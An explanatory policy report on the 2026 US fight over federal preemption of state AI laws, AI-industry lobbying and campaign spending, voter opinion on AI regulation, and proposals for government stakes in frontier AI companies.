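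A president has even less power. He can order federal lawyers to argue that a state law is invalid, but a court decides whether they are right. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. He wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

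Congress's power to block state AI laws is also limited. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting. It held that Congress can regulate private people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. A federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, comes close to giving such an order. Its defenders would compare it to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which freed airlines from state price controls without imposing federal ones. The Court regards that law as valid because it gives airlines a right to set their own prices.

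### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead tied a pause to new federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter pause with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, then changed her mind and helped lead the effort to remove the pause from the bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once the pause was clearly going to fail.

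That November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding it to that year's defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

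Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over once networks are built. The threat to funding may influence a state legislature more than a lawsuit, since a state can lose money long before a court rules on its law. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to federal grants, and Congress had just refused to attach this one. A state that lost money could make a strong case that the president had no authority to withhold it.

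On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework did not change any state's law.

Trump's order told the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to alter a model's truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deception. On 1 July the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which names Colorado's AI Act as the kind of law that federal law preempts "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

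The theory is that a company might have to adjust a hiring model's accurate results to satisfy Colorado, and would then be deceiving the employers who use it. State and federal law would conflict if Colorado required the company to hide the adjustment. Otherwise the company could obey both by telling employers about it. A policy statement also only describes how an agency interprets the law. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and based on *Wyeth*, a court would probably not defer to the FTC on this.

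### What federal pressure did in Utah and Colorado

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google sales manager, introduced a frontier AI bill, HB 286, in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. It would also have required them to report incidents to the state within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

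HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the majority leader of the state Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House did not need a legal power to get this result, and Republican legislators who rely on a Republican president's goodwill had good reason to listen. But the letter did little visible harm to Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

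Colorado's 2024 act, which targeted discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate unlawfully. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

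It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the change. Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it under pressure from businesses. The suits probably helped the people who already wanted a weaker law.

The pressure had much less effect in other states. Hochul signed New York's act days after Trump's order, Illinois passed its bill about six months later, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. All three states have Democratic governors.

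### The bipartisan draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support federal preemption of state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

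The 269-page draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It exempted generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules on how people deploy or use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

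Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three laws. The draft would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and it had no equivalent requirement to help authors or artists who wanted that information.

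On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators feared that companies would use the word "development" to challenge state laws that the sponsors meant to spare. The concern is reasonable, because while training a model, a developer makes many decisions about how people can use it, such as which requests it refuses.

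### What the FRONTIER Act would do

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It took up only the frontier safety part of their draft. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive incident reports.

Its duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual outside audit. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a federally licensed verification organisation would have to assess the company continuously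 and report at least every six months. These organisations would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, while the annual auditor would check whether it follows its own framework.

The bill would also fill the gap in federal power that led the Commerce Department to use export controls against Claude Fable 5. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the department would have to disclose its evidence and justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it.

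This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had argued that Congress should urgently fix the use of legally doubtful powers that give companies no fair process. But officials could still impose export controls by giving a different reason, such as a risk that foreign spies would use the model. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

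The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over what state governments buy. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI for negligence under state law. But anyone hurt in a catastrophe could sue the model's licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct.

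The bill does not define "new," which is a weakness in the drafting. A state could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the act. A company could respond by citing the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so the states would have a serious argument until a court settled the point.

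The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would change Section 9 to floor preemption, under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her office had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

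Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

### What would happen to a state audit rule

A state might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor once a year. Fiefia has said that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits.

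Under the House's ten-year moratorium, the state could have kept this law but not enforced it until 2035. No federal audit requirement would have replaced it, so a developer could have dismissed its auditor the day the moratorium began. Under the Senate's version, the state could have kept enforcing the law if it gave up the broadband money.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also block the state law, since outside auditing is one of the section's three subjects. The state might save a duty that exactly copied the federal one by arguing that it imposed nothing "new". Otherwise the federal audit would replace the state's, and in some ways it is a good one. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer and would see unredacted records. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's attorney general could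 receive the incident reports and sue a developer that skipped its audit.

But Section 9 would take effect as soon as the act became law, while companies would have a year to arrange the federal audit, so no audit might be required for up to a year. A developer that trained a frontier model but had spent less than $1 billion in three years would never need a federal audit, and the state could not require one. The federal government could also take over enforcement. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation as a state, the state's case would stop, and a lenient federal settlement could end it permanently.

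A federal floor would let the state keep auditing smaller developers, because covering more companies is clearly more protective. A state that required audits every six months could keep that rule too. But if the state covered more developers and let them hire auditors they partly own, its law would be stronger than the federal one in coverage and weaker in auditor independence.

Federal health privacy rules already deal with this problem. They let state law survive where it is "more stringent", judged one provision at a time. Under that approach, the state would keep its wider coverage but lose its weak independence rule. Trahan's bill will need similar instructions, or courts will spend years deciding which state laws survive.

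### The case for one national standard

A developer that hosts its model on its own computers usually sells the same model in all fifty states. If California requires the company to train it differently, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote in California. Congress represents everyone who would live with the rule. This is the best democratic argument for federal preemption of state rules, and it applies most strongly to frontier models. Federal agencies can also use classified intelligence about hackers and weapons that state offices will rarely see.

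The industry usually objects to the cost of complying with differing state laws. On 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that supported Anthropic in court, said that some states' online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they could use to do it. He warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

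In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI and that faster adoption would make businesses more productive, which would raise tax revenue. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as he assumes, most of the gain shrinks by about half. CCIA chose these assumptions itself, and the total is not an estimate of what companies spend on compliance.

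The estimate is also weak evidence about frontier rules. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most kinds of state AI law alone, including rules for employers, protections for children and controls on government use. The frontier laws it would displace are few and similar. California's law, Utah's failed bill and the federal bill all set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a company that can report an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can easily meet California's 15-day one. The patchwork argument is stronger as a warning about the future, since states that legislate later don't have to copy California.

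### The case for the states

The states' simplest argument is that Congress has not acted. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to copy. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument. Its sponsors had California's and New York's laws to work from, and its framework, reporting and disclosure duties closely resemble the ones in those laws.

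States also worry that they would be unable to respond to new problems. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the time limit in the June draft of the federal bill. The bill as introduced has no time limit, which makes his objection stronger. The companies that made the 2023 commitments did not foresee this year's break-ins by AI agents, and Congress may be no better at foreseeing the next kind of incident. A permanent clause could stop states from acting on it until Congress amended the law. The under secretary could update the federal rules every year, but that would help only if the administration in office wanted to update them.

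Brad Carson, a critic of OpenAI's Pentagon contract and president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting this test than the moratorium did, because it adds audits and emergency powers that California's law lacks. It falls short where it bars states from regulating companies that it does not cover.

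Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Section 9(b) divides responsibility in nearly the same way. Yet his own bill went into the area he would leave to Washington by requiring safety plans for frontier models. These positions are consistent if he thinks states should act on catastrophic risk only until Congress does. In that case, he opposes early preemption more than preemption in general.

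Butler proposes a compromise between the two camps. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law, and courts to strike down state rules only where they directly conflict with that law. With a federal standard that high, few states would need to exceed it, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want. That standard would also burden the companies more than any bill they have supported so far.

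### Where Republicans divide

Trump's officials want preemption because they think state rules slow American companies down. Many Republicans outside the administration disagree, some because they defend state power on principle and others because they distrust technology companies, especially with children. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Nearly half of the state legislators who signed the letter against it were Republicans.

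The disagreement is partly about the terms of preemption. Sen. Marsha Blackburn helped kill the moratorium, but a Republican AI bill drafted by her office also has a preemption section. Like many on both sides, she seems to object less to a national standard than to a ban on state rules without enough federal rules to replace them.

Democrats are also divided, but they are moving towards a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules. He would reject one that set a ceiling on them, and he is drafting a testing and audit bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

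### What could pass

Lawmakers were trying to use the year-end defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea. Lau and colleagues do not mention federal preemption of state AI laws among the AI additions to the bill that they describe.

Democrats won both chambers in November, so in 2027 they will probably start with a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states can exceed. But their 56 Senate seats leave them four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto a bill that lets California keep stricter rules. Republicans who dislike preemption might supply the votes, though some of them also dislike federal regulation. Jung, who works at the free-market group TechFreedom, argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise, and a floor now requires one too.

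Companies also have reason to bargain, because without a federal law the state rules stay and more will probably follow. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, this time as a state senator. Neither he nor Butler expects Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expects some federal action but doubts that it will be comprehensive.

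## How do AI companies influence the politicians who regulate them?

AI companies and their investors spent record sums on lobbying and elections in 2026, and some of the election money went to opposing sides of the fight over regulation. The companies also hire former officials, and a few chief executives can call the president directly. Voters grew more hostile to the industry that year, and in November they gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress.

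### Lobbying

Companies that pay people to lobby federal officials must file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which subjects they raised. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

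Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, slightly more than those three reported in total (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Anthropic's spending has grown quickly, from $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026) to about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026.

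The older companies still employ far more lobbyists. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 in total in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, and over half worked for Alphabet or Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic reported lobbying on a bill that would make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a spending total can't show whether a company got what it wanted.

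Much of this lobbying seeks government support as well as less regulation. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were arguing for a government industrial policy as much as trying to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

### Staff who change sides

Companies hire people who know how agencies work. OpenAI chose a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and a former Pentagon official to oversee its limits on military use. In 2025 Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI testing institute that later became CAISI. People also move from industry into government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came from Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers.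 Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force came from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

The government needs some people from AI companies because few of its own staff have worked on large models. But an official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and a former executive may see policy the way their old employer does. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave, but they can advise a new employer behind the scenes immediately. A handful of appointments is too few to show how often these ties change a decision.

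### Direct access to the president

Lobbying filings reveal little about what a chief executive tells the president, because employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register as lobbyists. The best-documented case is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who became close to Trump and spent months pressing for looser limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 officials decided to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Lau and colleagues. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Earlier export limits had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, while Nvidia's reported lobbying spending for 2025 was at most $6 million. Trump had his own reasons for the decision, including a share of the revenue,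 so the timing doesn't prove that Huang persuaded him.

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports that he had had an affair with a woman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, and the directors reinstated him 11 days later. Owing his job to Trump would make it hard for Huang to oppose him.

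Access to officials can also hurt a competitor. Amazon's chief executive called the administration about Claude Fable 5 the day before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take it offline. He may have been right about the model's flaw, but the public has only secondhand accounts of what he said.

### Two campaign networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money from people and companies, as long as it does not coordinate its advertising with candidates. It must disclose its donors. Nonprofit groups can also run advertisements about issues, usually without disclosing their donors.

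Leading the Future, a political funding network that began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, by building a large fund to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main committee with a Democratic arm, Think Big; a Republican arm, American Mission; and a nonprofit that can hide its donors. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

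Public First, founded a few months later, supports stricter regulation. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million to the network. Anthropic prohibited the use of its own money for election activity, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

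That condition restricts a group less than it seems to, because the group can pay for its office and issue campaigns with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other money on candidates. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but only about $40 million of the $80 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Public First may have raised more by November, or its total may include issue advertising that Anthropic does not consider election activity.

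Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, less than Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, whose safety group wants tougher rules, was therefore wrong about these two networks when he complained in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Some individual donors spent far more than either network. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

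### What the companies say they want

AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have over a new model. The table gives the main differences between their policy statements, as compared in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's entry comes from a 2023 document, so the company's position may have changed.

| Company | Who would check a new model | Could the government stop a release? | Outside audits |
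|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, if the model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Yes, with rules to keep assessors independent, such as assigning them at random |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with a larger role | The proposal does not address this | Yes |
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | No general power to block | Yes, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
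| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models | Yes, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of the licence |
| Meta | Government staff see partly trained models during training | No | Not mentioned |

Anthropic would keep state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. OpenAI wants state laws to lead towards a national standard, with the federal government in charge of national security and highly technical reviews. Google hasn't taken an explicit position on whether federal law should override state laws.

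The vague parts of the companies' proposals would affect how strict regulation is. OpenAI's proposed central testing body could be a strong regulator or an office that writes reports, depending on whether it can halt a release. The phrases "significant risk" in Anthropic's proposal and "significantly more capable" in Google's would determine which models the rules cover, so Congress would have to turn them into measurable thresholds. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Its proposal would give the government early access to a model but no stated power to act on what it found.

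Companies can also shape a rule by lobbying over who enforces it. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* compares OpenAI's support for CAISI with the lobbying of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. In 2022 he asked Congress to put digital assets under an underfunded commodities regulator instead of the more aggressive SEC. The column also notes that nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian agency, which is a good reason to build on it. The comparison would be fairer if OpenAI opposed giving CAISI enforcement powers, but its proposal leaves that open.

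### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. In AI, critics mostly suspect the leading developers of wanting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business.

Open-weight models are the other target. Anyone can download and run one, often more cheaply than they can buy access to a leading American model, and many of the best are Chinese. A law that made developers monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would suit companies that keep their models on their own computers, because developers that had published their weights could do neither.

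Critics are suspicious of the timing of AI companies' warnings about Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials about these models, and Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were only slightly more than four months behind the best closed American ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites both reports and quotes Max von Thun, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, who warned against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". The White House's unpublished testing framework gives this warning some support, because the largest developers have seen it and most smaller ones have not.

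One reply is that the rules now under discussion mostly burden the leading companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. A start-up would have to become very successful before most of these duties applied to it. This reply answers the complaint about small companies better than the one about open weights, because a large developer that had published a model's weights would be unable to obey an order to withdraw it.

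A company can also be self-interested and right. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the developers asking for a slowdown have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". The danger that people will strip the safeguards from a downloaded model is the same no matter who points it out. The best way to judge a proposed rule is to ask whether it would still make sense if a university had proposed it, and whether it also restricts the company that wants it.

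People tend to use "regulatory capture" for companies that ask for regulation, but the charge applies at least as well to companies that want fewer rules, because an industry that persuades legislators to do nothing has captured them just as effectively. Leading the Future's donors have an obvious financial motive, since they would save money if Congress replaced state laws with a light federal one.

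If a company campaigned for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, that would be good evidence of sincerity, but clear cases are hard to find. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, though the law mostly required things Anthropic already did. Anthropic lost a lot of business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but that dispute was about its own product, not a rule for the industry. The closest case is probably its support for a federal power to block models, which continued after the Fable 5 shutdown. Along with that power, which could hurt it later, Anthropic was asking for a fair procedure that would have protected it in June.

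### What the campaign money achieved

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17, according to NDTV Profit. The first figure is much less impressive than it looks, because Leading the Future gave heavily to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. By The Intercept's count, only about 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive general elections.

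The races in which the groups took a real risk are more informative. Counts of the spending differ slightly between sources.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th House district (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future: $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
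| Montana, 1st House district | American Mission: over $500,000 for Republican Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | American Mission: over $500,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina, Valerie Foushee's House seat (Democratic primary) | Public First: over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
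| California, Scott Wiener's House race | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |
| California, Jimmy Gomez's House seat | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against Gomez and $300,000 for his opponent | Gomez lost |

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that started in June to oppose industry money. Most of the figures on losing candidates come from *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News), and those for Foushee and for Graham's last weeks come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

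Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future, so money does not seem to have decided the race. Many people still treated his defeat as proof of the industry's power, because he had written New York's RAISE Act and Leading the Future had set out to stop him. Leading the Future also lost some support over the contest. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests by OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

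Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Public First may get more for its money because it helped elect people who had already written state AI laws, including Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI Act. Both sides also supported members of Congress who shape AI bills. Public First backed Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, and Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

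A fund like this can work without winning elections if it scares legislators away from the subject. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, thinks intimidation was Leading the Future's aim. The election probably weakened that threat. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. Opponents of regulation still have the easier task, because they only need to block a bill in one chamber or persuade the president to veto it.

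### What voters said and did

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% less. Most Republicans also wanted more.

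Voters are less sure whom to trust with the job. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. But in a June poll by Fox News, 52% called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% considered big government the greater threat. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026).

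In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count in which voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local contests over data centres across ten states.

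These results are better evidence of opinion on data centres than on frontier models. NBC put both into one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue agents could give the same answer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which researchers asked people who opposed local data centres to explain why. The most common reason was the environment, mentioned by 28% of respondents, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party loyalty and ideology. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he championed them.

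AI wasn't the main issue in the 2026 elections. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher, and most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but they would probably have done well anyway. They can fairly claim that voters want tighter control of the industry, but they can't work out from the results which rules to write.

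### What the new majority has promised

From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican agreement. Lau and colleagues list AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects Democrats have promised to investigate. Senate leader Chuck Schumer singled out Nvidia and the administration. House Democrats have already begun to examine whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, but they have not shown that the holdings did.

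Democrats have not settled who will lead this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, did not rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate leader to Schumer on 1 December. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members has also formed to write bills and help Congress respond when AI systems fail, but it cannot issue subpoenas.

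The companies are adjusting to the new majority. Before Huang's scheduled testimony to Congress in early December, Nvidia went looking for Democratic lobbyists.

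## Should the government own or run frontier AI?

Companies spend money on politicians because officials make rules for them. Public ownership could also give officials a vote or a veto over what a company does. The most extreme form is full nationalization, in which the government owns or operates the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The warning is fair because a government can own shares in a company without controlling it, or control a company without owning shares.

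In an interview published on 1 October 2026, *TIME* asked Trump whether he would nationalize the leading AI developers, and he said no. When it asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### What officials could decide

| Arrangement | American precedent | What officials could newly decide | What would stay out of reach |
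|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant customer | Lockheed Martin, which sells mostly to the US government | Which abilities and safeguards the company builds for its main buyer | What it sells to everyone else |
| Minority shareholder | Intel, 2025 | Very little beyond a vote at shareholder meetings | Anything the other shareholders oppose |
| Veto share | US Steel, 2025 | Whether listed decisions, such as a release or a sale of the company, may go ahead | What the company does instead |
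| Joint national project | The Manhattan Project | What to train, when to pause and who gets the result | The companies' other business |
| Full nationalization | Conrail, the freight railway, 1976 | Everything, including prices, pay and closure | Only what Congress or the Constitution forbids |

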